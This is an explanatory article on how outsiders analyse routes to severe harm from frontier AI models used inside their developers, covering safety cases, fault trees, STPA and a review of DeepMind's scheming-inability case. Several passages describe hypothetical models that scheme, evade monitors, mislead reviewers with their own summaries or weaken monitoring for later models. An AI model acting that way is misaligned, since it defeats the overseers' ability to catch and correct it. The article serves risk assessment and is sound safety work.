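# Independent Risk-Pathway Analysis for Frontier AI Models Used Inside Their Developers

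## Internal deployment, safety arguments and risk pathways

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, first use them internally to work on the company's software, experiments, training data and tests of other models. A risk-pathway analysis systematically lists the causal routes by which a model could lead to severe harm. For each route, it includes the necessary conditions, the systems involved and a judgement of how plausible the route is. Developers do some version of this analysis when they argue that a model is safe to use. People outside the companies have begun to draw up their own lists and compare them with the developers' lists.

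### Why internal use matters

Developers can use a new model internally for weeks or months before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) traces one case through Anthropic's documents. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. For GPT-5, it is known only that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses risks from AI, had access for three weeks before release. OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer.

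More recent figures come from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models there, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence about productivity, though it is good evidence that staff were already relying on the model.

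An internal model's access matters at least as much as how long it stays internal. Delaney and colleagues point to access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a model, which anyone who copies them can run). Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Very few outsiders monitor internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that public release brings scrutiny and that companies often fix problems once they become visible. Internal use doesn't expose problems to outsiders in this way, although it shapes the systems that the public gets later.

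Researchers define "internal deployment" differently. Kwon and Casper, among others, reserve the term for systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, model evaluation or the upkeep of core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. The second definition seems better for tracing routes to harm, because a model that edits training code can do the same damage after its public launch as before.

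Some evidence suggests that developers will keep more models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to keep future models in-house permanently. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot measure the capability gap they describe. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

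Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that if a company does not trust its monitors to catch members of the public misusing a model, it has even less reason to trust them in the data centre where that model helps to build its successor. This is slightly overstated, because keeping a model in-house does prevent outsiders from using it to get help with a weapon, though it does not block any of the risk pathways that run through the company's own systems.

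Patel also expects the gap to widen, because preparing a public release takes work that doesn't advance research. He is arguing from incentives, and the known gaps (six months, at least three weeks, six weeks) show no steady lengthening. His better point is that when progress is faster, more of it happens in the same number of weeks. METR estimates, according to The Indian Express, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

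### Safety cases and their parts

A safety case is the most formal way to argue that a model is safe to use. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The paper quotes the standard definition, which ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for one use does not carry over to another.

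Suppose a couple with a garden pond have invited friends and their two-year-old to lunch. Their **claim** is that the child cannot fall into the water during the visit. Their **argument** is that a fence surrounds the pond, the gate is the only way through, and she cannot work the latch. Their **evidence** is the height of the fence and five minutes spent watching her fail to open the gate. People tend to leave out the argument, but her failure to open the gate supports the claim only if someone explains why she could not get through any other way.

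A **defeater** is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The couple's claim leaves out the paddling pool behind the shed. Their inference fails if a guest carrying plates wedges the gate open, because the latch only works when the gate is shut. Their evidence is weak if the child was tired or not interested in the gate while they watched. These doubts don't prove that she will end up in the pond. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a table of defeaters for an AI safety case, treats an open defeater as a sign of where the case needs more evidence or argument. The couple could address the problem of guests with full hands by fitting a spring that pulls the gate shut.

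Suppose the couple had instead emailed the child's parents to say that the pond has a fence, that she doesn't seem able to open the latch and that they consider the risk very low. That would be closer to a **risk report**, a developer's published assessment of the risk its models pose, which is less formally structured than a safety case. Anthropic publishes such reports, and rules in California, New York and the EU now call for something similar. A risk report is easier to write than a safety case, but readers must work out which evidence supports which claim before they can question the evidence or the claim.

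*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between direct assertions of safety, claims that hold only under stated constraints, and claims that rest on capability. The couple's reliance on the latch rests on a capability claim, that the child is safe because there is something she cannot do. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a similar argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Barrett and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The company argued that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act without its overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that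 knowledge. The company offered test results as evidence that the model falls short of the abilities it would need.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The wedged gate is a small example of such a risk. The couple could test the latch a hundred times without discovering it, because finding it requires someone to think through what will happen during the lunch.

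### What a risk pathway is

A risk pathway is a causal route from a model's use, through intermediate events, to a defined harm. Barrett and colleagues describe one in which neither the engineer nor the model intends harm.

An engineer gives a coding agent (an AI model that can edit files and run programs by itself) broad privileges on systems close to the ones that serve customers. The agent changes some application code and a configuration setting, such as the number of requests a service will accept. It submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes the automated checks, and a human reviewer approves it without noticing that the new setting makes an outage more likely. When traffic then rises within its normal range, the service fails. The failure spreads, and payment processors, airlines and hospitals that run on the company's cloud lose their systems.

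The cause here is an ordinary configuration error, the weakened safeguard is the review, and the consequence is an outage with large economic losses. Writing out the steps helps an analyst identify what would interrupt each one, such as narrower permissions, a reviewer who checks settings against expected traffic, or a quick way to undo the change. The analyst can also identify the capabilities the model needs, which for this route are writing and modifying code. Barrett and colleagues list stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary, and they judge the scenario moderately plausible where a company has no further layers of defence.

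They class it as a harm-materialisation pathway, a route by which a model directly causes severe harm. If the same unnoticed error had been in a tool that monitors AI agents, it could have begun a precursor pathway, in which the current model weakens safeguards that a later model could get past.

Part of the outage route resembles real events at Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff using the company's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages. Amazon disputed this, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. It said there was only one outage, in December, which affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or person. Amazon then required peer review for access to production systems, which serve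 customers. The dispute resumed in March over several more outages. An internal briefing note listed the use of generative AI as a contributing factor, but Amazon told IT Brew, for *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026), that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

The December case supports the start of the route, where someone has more access than the job needs. It does not show an error getting past a reviewer, and the harm was slight, as Amazon received no customer inquiries about the incident. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers that bears on the review step. In it, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells code-scanning software, which is a reason for some caution about these numbers.

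A **capability score** records how a model did on a set of tests, and is easily mistaken for a pathway. A model could score zero for stealth and the outage could still happen, because no step in that pathway requires stealth.

A **hazard category**, such as "misalignment" or "cyberattack", names a group of dangers without identifying who would have to make a mistake or which system would have to fail. Routes to harm can also fall outside the chosen categories. Delaney and colleagues focus their reporting guide on two threats, autonomous misbehaviour by AI and malicious insiders, and expressly exclude unintended failures, such as faulty code from a model that is not capable enough for the task. That is a reasonable limit, but a developer could follow the guide fully and never mention the outage route.

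A **forecast** gives the probability of an event by some date. The judgement that the outage route is "moderately plausible" has no date and holds only while the extra defences are missing. If a company adds them, the judgement changes, but that doesn't mean an earlier prediction was wrong.

### Who writes the analyses and who checks them

Developers write most of these analyses and are in the best position to do so because they know which teams use the model, what permissions it has and which monitors cover it.

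The outsiders who check them are few and varied. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for free use of their models. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters. Charnock and colleagues report that these bodies found weaknesses and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Barrett and colleagues were a team of six from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the nonprofit SaferAI. Each worked about a day a week for three months, and the team had little contact with Google DeepMind.

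Barrett and colleagues give confirmation bias as the first reason not to leave risk-pathway analysis to the people who know the system best. Someone who has spent months making a system safe will tend to look for evidence that it is safe, and to find it. They will also tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. The remedy, which the reviewers take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is to bring in people who set out to show that the system is unsafe.

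Incentives also conflict, because the company that judges the risk bears the cost of a delay and is under heavy commercial pressure to release. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Either kind of bias can arise without anyone acting in bad faith.

Risk reports can also contain simple mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A reader who had only the summary would probably have missed this, though the error is not proof of bias.

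With a public product, customers and independent testers would catch some of these problems. For internal models, the public has had to rely mostly on the companies for details of the technology and its risks, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) observes. Outside review only partly solves this, because reviewers depend on the developer for access and often for permission to publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

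The evidence on how well outsiders can do this work is uneven. The case for listing risk pathways rests on logic and on long practice in safety engineering. The Gemini 2.5 Pro review tests how much of this work a team can do with published documents, while METR's work at Anthropic and its Frontier Risk Report on four companies show what inside access adds. Reviewers can also compare imagined pathways with real ones from the AI agent incidents of 2026, including the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Studies of what developers disclose are relevant throughout, since a reviewer can only trace a pathway through systems that somebody has described.

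## The logical case for listing routes to harm, and the methods for doing it

Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a form that any developer could use: severe harm requires two abilities, the model lacks at least one of them, so the model cannot cause severe harm. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two abilities were stealth and situational awareness.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. Developers check the second premise by testing what the model can do, but those tests provide no evidence about the first.

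The first premise means that every route to harm requires both A and B. Nobody can judge that without going through the routes, just as the couple with the pond could not say the gate was the only way to the water without walking round the garden.

A single exception disproves the premise that harm is impossible without stealth, and Barrett and colleagues looked for exceptions in history. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. Neither disaster involved stealth. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because its estimated cost meets the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion for severe economic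 harm, while Knight Capital's loss doesn't. The CrowdStrike case is enough to refute the premise, though neither case shows how likely an AI model is to cause such an accident.

A developer could respond by claiming only that severe harm through scheming requires stealth. This is almost trivially true, because scheming is covert by definition, but it supports a narrower decision. Someone still has to show that the other routes to harm are acceptable, and they need a list to know what those routes are.

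More thorough testing helps a little. If it shows that the model lacks both A and B, the first premise can be weaker, because each route only has to require A or B. The argument still wouldn't rule out the outage route described earlier, which requires neither.

A developer can also close routes without listing them. A model that cannot write to anything outside a sealed test environment cannot cause the outage or take many other routes that nobody has thought of. This argument has the same form as before ("every route passes through the boundary"), but the premise is easier to check because engineers built the boundary and can inspect it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates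 of the wider risk. However, companies want the models they use internally to edit code and run experiments, so a tight boundary removes much of the reason for using them.

Writing a safety case does not also produce a list of routes to harm. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe, while someone building scenarios tries to think through the ways it could go wrong. Safety-case writers also often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. That may be a sensible way to make an argument, but it leaves out the sequence of events an analyst would need to trace a failure.

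### What reviewers use the list for

Barrett and colleagues give three reasons for analysing risk pathways, one of which is to decide how much rigour to demand. A reviewer should want much stronger evidence if there are plausible routes to severe harm than if the worst plausible result is a few hours of lost work.

A reviewer can also use the list to test whether the developer's threat model is complete. For each route, the reviewer writes down the abilities it requires and compares them with those the developer says are necessary.

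Finally, it identifies the systems whose failure could lead to harm. In the outage example, a developer who worried only about stealth would probably focus on monitoring the agent for suspicious behaviour and might never ask whether the automated checks cover configuration settings.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers draw up their own list, first individually and then as a group, before they read the developer's. This takes time, but it keeps everybody from starting with the same few scenarios and agreeing that they seem comprehensive.

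### Whether an incomplete list is any use

Nobody can prove such a list complete, which is the obvious objection to making one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have established catalogues of attack steps, and there are no historical cases of loss of control to start from. The paper concludes that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk.

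This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a list to show that a model is safe, but much less of one for a reviewer testing a developer's claim. The developer's claim covers all routes, so one credible route that breaks the rule is enough to defeat it, however many others the reviewer has missed. Whoever claims that harm "requires" something has to argue that no routes have been left out.

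Each additional system that a reviewer identifies is useful, even if the list is incomplete. Omissions more easily undermine the judgement about rigour, because a reviewer who misses the worst route will ask for too little evidence.

When reviewers search for new routes to harm and find none, that is some evidence for the developer's threat model, but it is unclear how much. It depends on who searched, for how long and by what method. A short brainstorm should count for less than a search through every system the model can access.

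### What missing routes do to the numbers

The probabilities in this part are invented, to show how the arithmetic works.

Suppose a developer has analysed one route to severe harm and puts its probability at 0.001 over some period, but has overlooked a second, independent route with a probability of 0.02. The chance that neither leads to harm is 0.999 × 0.98, or about 0.979. The chance of severe harm is therefore about 0.021, roughly 21 times the developer's figure. Eliminating the first route completely would only reduce the total from 0.021 to 0.020.

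Precursor pathways have a less obvious effect. Suppose the chance that a later model causes severe harm is 0.01 if the company's monitoring is intact and 0.10 if an earlier model has weakened it. The chance that the earlier model weakens it is 0.2. The overall chance of harm is:

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028

If an analyst assumed that monitoring was intact, their estimate would be wrong by a factor of nearly three. Halving the chance of the precursor would reduce the total to 0.019, even though the precursor doesn't directly hurt anyone.

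Precursors also make routes depend on each other. Suppose the later model has two routes to harm, and weakened monitoring raises the probability of each from 0.01 to 0.10. Each route now has an overall probability of 0.028. If they were independent, the chance of both leading to harm would be 0.028 × 0.028, or about 0.0008. But both become more likely in the same circumstances. If the shared monitoring is the only link between them, the correct calculation is:

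0.2 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021

That is more than two and a half times what the product rule gives. The chance that *at least one* route leads to harm hardly changes (0.054 instead of 0.055). Dependence therefore matters a lot when harm requires several things to go wrong together, but little when an analyst adds up a few rare routes.

Layers of safeguards are the most important example. Suppose an automated monitor misses 10% of harmful changes and a human reviewer also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful changes get past both. Now suppose they both rely on the agent's summary of its own work, and that summary misleads them both for 5% of harmful changes. Together they would then miss about 5.3%, and testing them separately would not reveal this because each could still miss 10% overall.

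There are good reasons to expect this sort of dependence inside an AI company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code will tend to confirm the stated intention instead of evaluating the code independently. It also describes how safeguards could weaken together over months, as staff accumulate exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and keep the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the same pressures push all of them towards weaker control. The paper's analysis is based on published descriptions of a typical developer's controls, so these are plausible mechanisms and not findings about any particular company.

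Most current risk models assume that the quantities they estimate are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is "rarely justified", partly because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. But dropping the assumption takes a lot of work, because five quantities have ten pairwise relationships to consider, and ten quantities have 45.

Touzet and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of conditional probabilities for each effect. The precursor calculation above is a very small Bayesian network, with an arrow from "monitoring weakened" to "severe harm". Where analysts know that two risks are correlated but not why, they can use a copula, a function that describes the dependence separately from the probability of each risk.

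### Where the numbers would come from

It may not be possible to estimate these probabilities for a real company, and Carlucci and colleagues decided not to try. They say that for loss of control there is no established way to divide a route into steps that an analyst can quantify, no past catastrophe to provide a base rate and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. They decline even to rank the hazards they found, because rankings based on the public record would falsely imply a quantitative basis.

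Jackson and colleagues add that nobody can check AI risk models against past events. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Adding detail can make a model more misleading, because each new quantity is another guess and the final figure looks more precise than it is.

I think this rules out quoting something like 0.021 as the risk from a real AI model, but numbers can still be used to compare routes. In the first example, the overlooked route could have a probability anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2, a hundredfold range, and still be more important than the covered one. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several risk models. Two models might give very different figures for expected damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which is useful to know. Where the models give different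 results about safeguards, the difference helps to locate the assumption that matters.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each choice. A reader can then dispute an assumption without first working out how an exact figure was calculated.

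### From scenarios to estimates

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as a combination of scenario building and risk estimation. To build a scenario, an analyst names the event that starts it and the conditions it needs, then lists the later events in causal order, including what people do. The analyst also marks each point where a safeguard could succeed or fail, and states the final harm. To estimate risk, the analyst assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

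For the outage route, this would mean estimating how often agents change settings that affect capacity, and how often the automated checks and a reviewer each miss a bad setting. A company could get some of these figures from its own records but would have to ask experts for others. Ideally, the experts would answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's reasoning and then revise their answers. If the answers are ranges, the analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value from each range thousands of times and shows the spread of results.

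Touzet and colleagues want analysts to do both jobs together because people who start with estimation tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure, which in AI is usually capability scores. A score can inform a risk estimate, but somebody has to specify which step of which route it affects.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) models misuse scenarios step by step. Murray and colleagues start with a baseline from historical data and ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each step. This is a good way to find the steps where AI makes the most difference. It is harder to apply to sabotage by an internal model because there is no historical baseline, and it covers only the scenarios that somebody chose to model.

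Wisakanto and colleagues try to make that choice more systematic by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. Traditionally, analysts break a large failure into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. The adapted version starts with an inventory of the AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors trace routes forward from each item towards harm, and backward from kinds of harm to whatever could enable them.

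They consider incompetence as well as competence at each stage. This is useful for internal deployment, because an assessor who asks what happens when a coding agent chooses settings badly has a good chance of finding the route to an outage, which an assessor looking only for dangerous abilities would probably miss.

Touzet and colleagues quote the formula that this method uses for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

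Each probability is conditional on the step before, so multiplying them does not assume independence. The word "misused" fits the outage badly because nobody in that scenario misuses anything, so an analyst would have to read it as "used in a way that starts the route".

The inventory can only prompt assessors to consider risks that fit its categories. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks will be entirely unforeseen and recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk to allow for them.

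### Fault trees and Khlaaf's objection

To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the harm at the top and works backward to what would be sufficient to cause it, joining causes with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. An event tree works forward from a single starting event through the success or failure of each safeguard.

Here is a simplified fault tree for severe harm, written as a formula:

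(misaligned aim AND stealth AND situational awareness) OR (configuration error AND failed checks AND missed review AND rise in traffic)

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is sufficient for the harm, but would not be if any event were removed. This tree has two, one on each side of the OR. Severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness only if both appear in every minimal cut set. Here they appear only in the first, so showing that the model lacks stealth rules out that set but not the second.

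Fault trees are good at exposing this kind of gap and at showing where only one safeguard stops an error from becoming a disaster. They handle gradual change less well. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees or event trees because both methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. If oversight erodes over a year through hundreds of small decisions, there may be no such event to put in the tree.

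Khlaaf (2023) objects more fundamentally in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argues that fault trees and similar techniques come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, because of faults in its design. For example, two parts of a program may wrongly access the same variable at the same time. That fault will remain until someone changes the design, and looking for a random failure rate will not uncover it. She thinks AI models have the same problem and others of their own.

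Wisakanto and colleagues agree with much of this. They point out that engineers can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates and combine those rates mathematically, but cannot do the same with a neural network. They add that an AI system may discover ways to fail that no one had included in a diagram.

Khlaaf is right that a failure rate for "the model", like the one engineers give a valve, would mean very little. Her objection has less force against the tree above, which contains no failure rates. The tree shows which combinations of events are sufficient for harm, whether the events are random or systematic. Analysts can also give a systematic fault a probability if they are clear about what the probability describes. For example, if a bad setting causes an outage every time traffic passes a certain level, the uncertainty is about whether the setting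 is there and how often traffic gets that high.

Her recommendations also support listing routes for a particular deployment. She advises assessing whole systems and defining the operating conditions under which a system should behave properly, because a general-purpose model otherwise has too many possible uses for its risk to be assessed. Internal deployment is a promising place to do this, because a developer can describe its own use of a model much more easily than predict what millions of customers will do.

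### Unsafe control actions

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a system-level method, to look for failures of control, whether or not any component breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four stages. First, the analyst identifies the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst maps who or what controls each process. The third stage is to identify how each command in that map could become unsafe, and the fourth is to work out what could cause each unsafe command.

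Carlucci and colleagues applied this method to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. One of the losses they list is people losing control over the company's infrastructure or code. One hazard that could lead to it is a mismatch between the safeguards and what the model can actually do. In their map, a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent all control the company's code.

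One of the commands in the map is the safety team's order to stop the agent. The order becomes unsafe if it comes too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues give two ways that could happen. The team might recognise the problem but need someone else's approval before acting, or the warning might sit in a queue before it reaches them. In either case, the order could come too late even if the monitor is accurate, the team's judgement is correct and the stop command works.

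*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the same method to AI systems, notes more generally that every component in a control loop can operate properly while the conditions around it still lead to a loss. STPA's advantage is that going through the commands one by one makes people more likely to think of a late stop command. Once somebody has thought of it, an analyst could easily add it to a fault tree.

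Stopping an agent too late is a realistic concern. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it has ended. By then, a reviewer might have merged the agent's change into the company's code.

Analysts can also use STPA to turn hazards into requirements. If the hazard is that safeguards don't match the model's abilities, the developer must keep the two matched, detect any mismatch, and respond to it by strengthening the safeguards or restricting the model. A reviewer can then ask the developer to name who is responsible for each requirement.

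The method does not provide probabilities, and its results depend heavily on the map. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different maps from the same sources and find different hazards. They also used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, which may have skewed what they considered.

To look for gradual erosion, they added the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts examine how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a dangerous result. Using it led them to consider what happens when a company upgrades its internal model overnight while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one. FRAM assumes that every person and system involved is trying to do its job, so it is poorly suited to analyzing a model that deliberately evades its monitors. A reviewer would still need scenarios that include an adversary to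 cover that possibility.

A lack of public information limited Carlucci and colleagues' analysis less than they expected. System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks contained enough information for them to build a plausible map and find hazards in it. However, they could not tell from those documents whether permission exceptions were accumulating anywhere, or how often a warning arrived too late to be useful.

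## A review from published documents: building the routes for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Carlucci and colleagues mapped a typical AI company. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues instead tried to work out how one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could cause severe harm while Google DeepMind used it internally. They relied almost entirely on what the company had published.

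The six reviewers worked part-time, for a total of roughly four months of one person's full-time work. They could spend only part of that time on the routes to harm, because the review also included checks on the argument's logic and on the company's test results. The team had contact with Google DeepMind only before the review began, when Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the safety case, clarified its main claim, and near the end, when the company had a chance to comment on a draft.

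The team used Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and examining safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create the framework, co-wrote the review. Some of the others had not worked on safety cases before, but together they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing.

The reviewers had no standard procedure to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports little consensus on how outsiders should assess frontier AI, what they should cover or what should happen to the results. Working at a distance, the reviewers wrote their own versions of documents they thought were missing, including a full analysis of risk pathways and a description of the system. They explain that with closer contact with the developer, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for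 these documents instead.

### Fixing the scope

The reviewers first asked what decision the safety case was meant to support. They read it alongside Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its test results. They still couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it deployed the model or had meant it as research.

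They judged the paper as if a deployment depended on it. This is the stricter choice and may be a little unfair to a research paper, but it makes little difference to the routes, because whether a route is open doesn't depend on the paper's purpose.

The meaning of "internal deployment" matters much more. Google DeepMind did not specify whether it meant use by its own staff or by anyone at Google, which runs Search, Android, Chrome, Gmail and a large cloud business. An agent that works on those products can affect billions of people. If only Google DeepMind's staff use the model, it can reach fewer systems, but Barrett and colleagues point out that this depends on how well the company separates Google DeepMind's systems from the rest of Google's. If that separation is weaker than the separation between Google and the internet, a model that only researchers use could still reach the products.

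The team also had to decide which causes of harm to include. The three categories in Google DeepMind's framework are misuse, AI research and misalignment. These leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned, and plain mistakes, which the company discusses as a separate risk in other work. The reviewers included mistakes, so two of their four routes don't require a misaligned model.

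### How much harm counts as severe

The safety case claims that the model cannot cause severe harm but does not define "severe harm". In earlier work, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers reply that society has not settled on one, so the developer must specify the scale of harm it means. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a counterexample is severe enough to refute the claim.

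Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and a harm scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The upper limit of 1,000 deaths seems to be left over from the British scale, which sorts harms into bands. In an appendix, the reviewers give the threshold as more than 100 deaths, with no upper limit, which is surely what they mean.

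Their definition differs from New York's in a way that affects the outage route. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", and requires that the model have done one of several listed things. The reviewers count any economic loss. A cloud outage mainly causes customers to lose some hours of business and may not damage any property, so it could be severe by the reviewers' definition but fall outside New York's. Someone who preferred the legal definition could therefore dismiss the outage route even if they accepted every step in it.

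### A model of the whole system

The reviewers next built a system model, with eleven components in four layers, to describe what they were reviewing. Google DeepMind's argument mostly treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as a language model that takes a prompt and produces an output, which people outside the system then check. The reviewers thought this was too simple for a model that staff use as an agent.

| Layer | Components |
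|---|---|
| People in charge | The person who sets the task; the person who reviews the work or intervenes |
| Orchestration | The agent software that runs the model; the assembly of prompts and context; memory |
| Inference | The language model itself |
| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logs; escalation and incident response |

The language model is only one of the eleven. The other ten help determine what it can find out, what it can change, and whether anyone notices in time.

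A model's abilities can also come from how it is combined with other parts of a system. Suppose a language model can't identify where it is running when tested by itself. Staff then put it inside an agent with a prompt that names the team and the project, a search tool that returns internal documents, and a memory that keeps notes from last week's work. The agent now has a good deal of information about its situation, although the language model hasn't changed. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues argue that situational awareness is not something a model simply has or lacks.

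A weakness of the system model is that it combines two human roles in one component. The reviewers distinguish three roles in their discussion: setting the task, examining outputs and alerts, and having the authority to block an action or take the system offline. Their model has only two human components, and the last two roles share the second. Carlucci and colleagues' example of a stop order that comes too late depends on separating those roles, because the person who sees the problem has to wait for someone else's approval.

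### Why reviewers should work alone first

Barrett and colleagues want reviewers to list routes on their own before they see anyone else's, partly because of availability bias, the tendency to think something is likely because an example comes easily to mind. Google DeepMind's paper discusses sabotage of code, research and decisions. A reviewer who has just read it will easily think of another form of sabotage, but will find it harder to think of an honest mistake in a configuration file.

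Doing the work themselves also teaches reviewers how the system fits together. Someone who has only read the developer's list may agree with every item without knowing which safeguard each one depends on.

The team's first reading of the safety case is some evidence for having reviewers start alone. Each member read it separately and wrote down their doubts. The combined lists already contained many of the problems that the team spent the next six weeks working out. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more of them. At the end of the project, the team went back to the lists and found several significant doubts that they hadn't developed. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

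The reviewers did not develop the routes as they recommend, however. They had all read Google DeepMind's paper by then, and they say they brainstormed the routes as a group. The review therefore provides only limited evidence about how well their recommended method works.

It may also have biased the team. They knew that the company's argument depended on stealth and situational awareness, and they had set out to show that the system was unsafe. People in that position will look hard for routes that need neither ability and may overestimate how plausible those routes are. The routes may still be right, but this is a reason to check each step instead of relying on the team's overall impression.

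A reviewer still has to read something beforehand to learn what the system is. A developer could solve this by sending the system description first and its threat model later. That wasn't possible for a team working from a paper that contained the threat model but no full description of the system.

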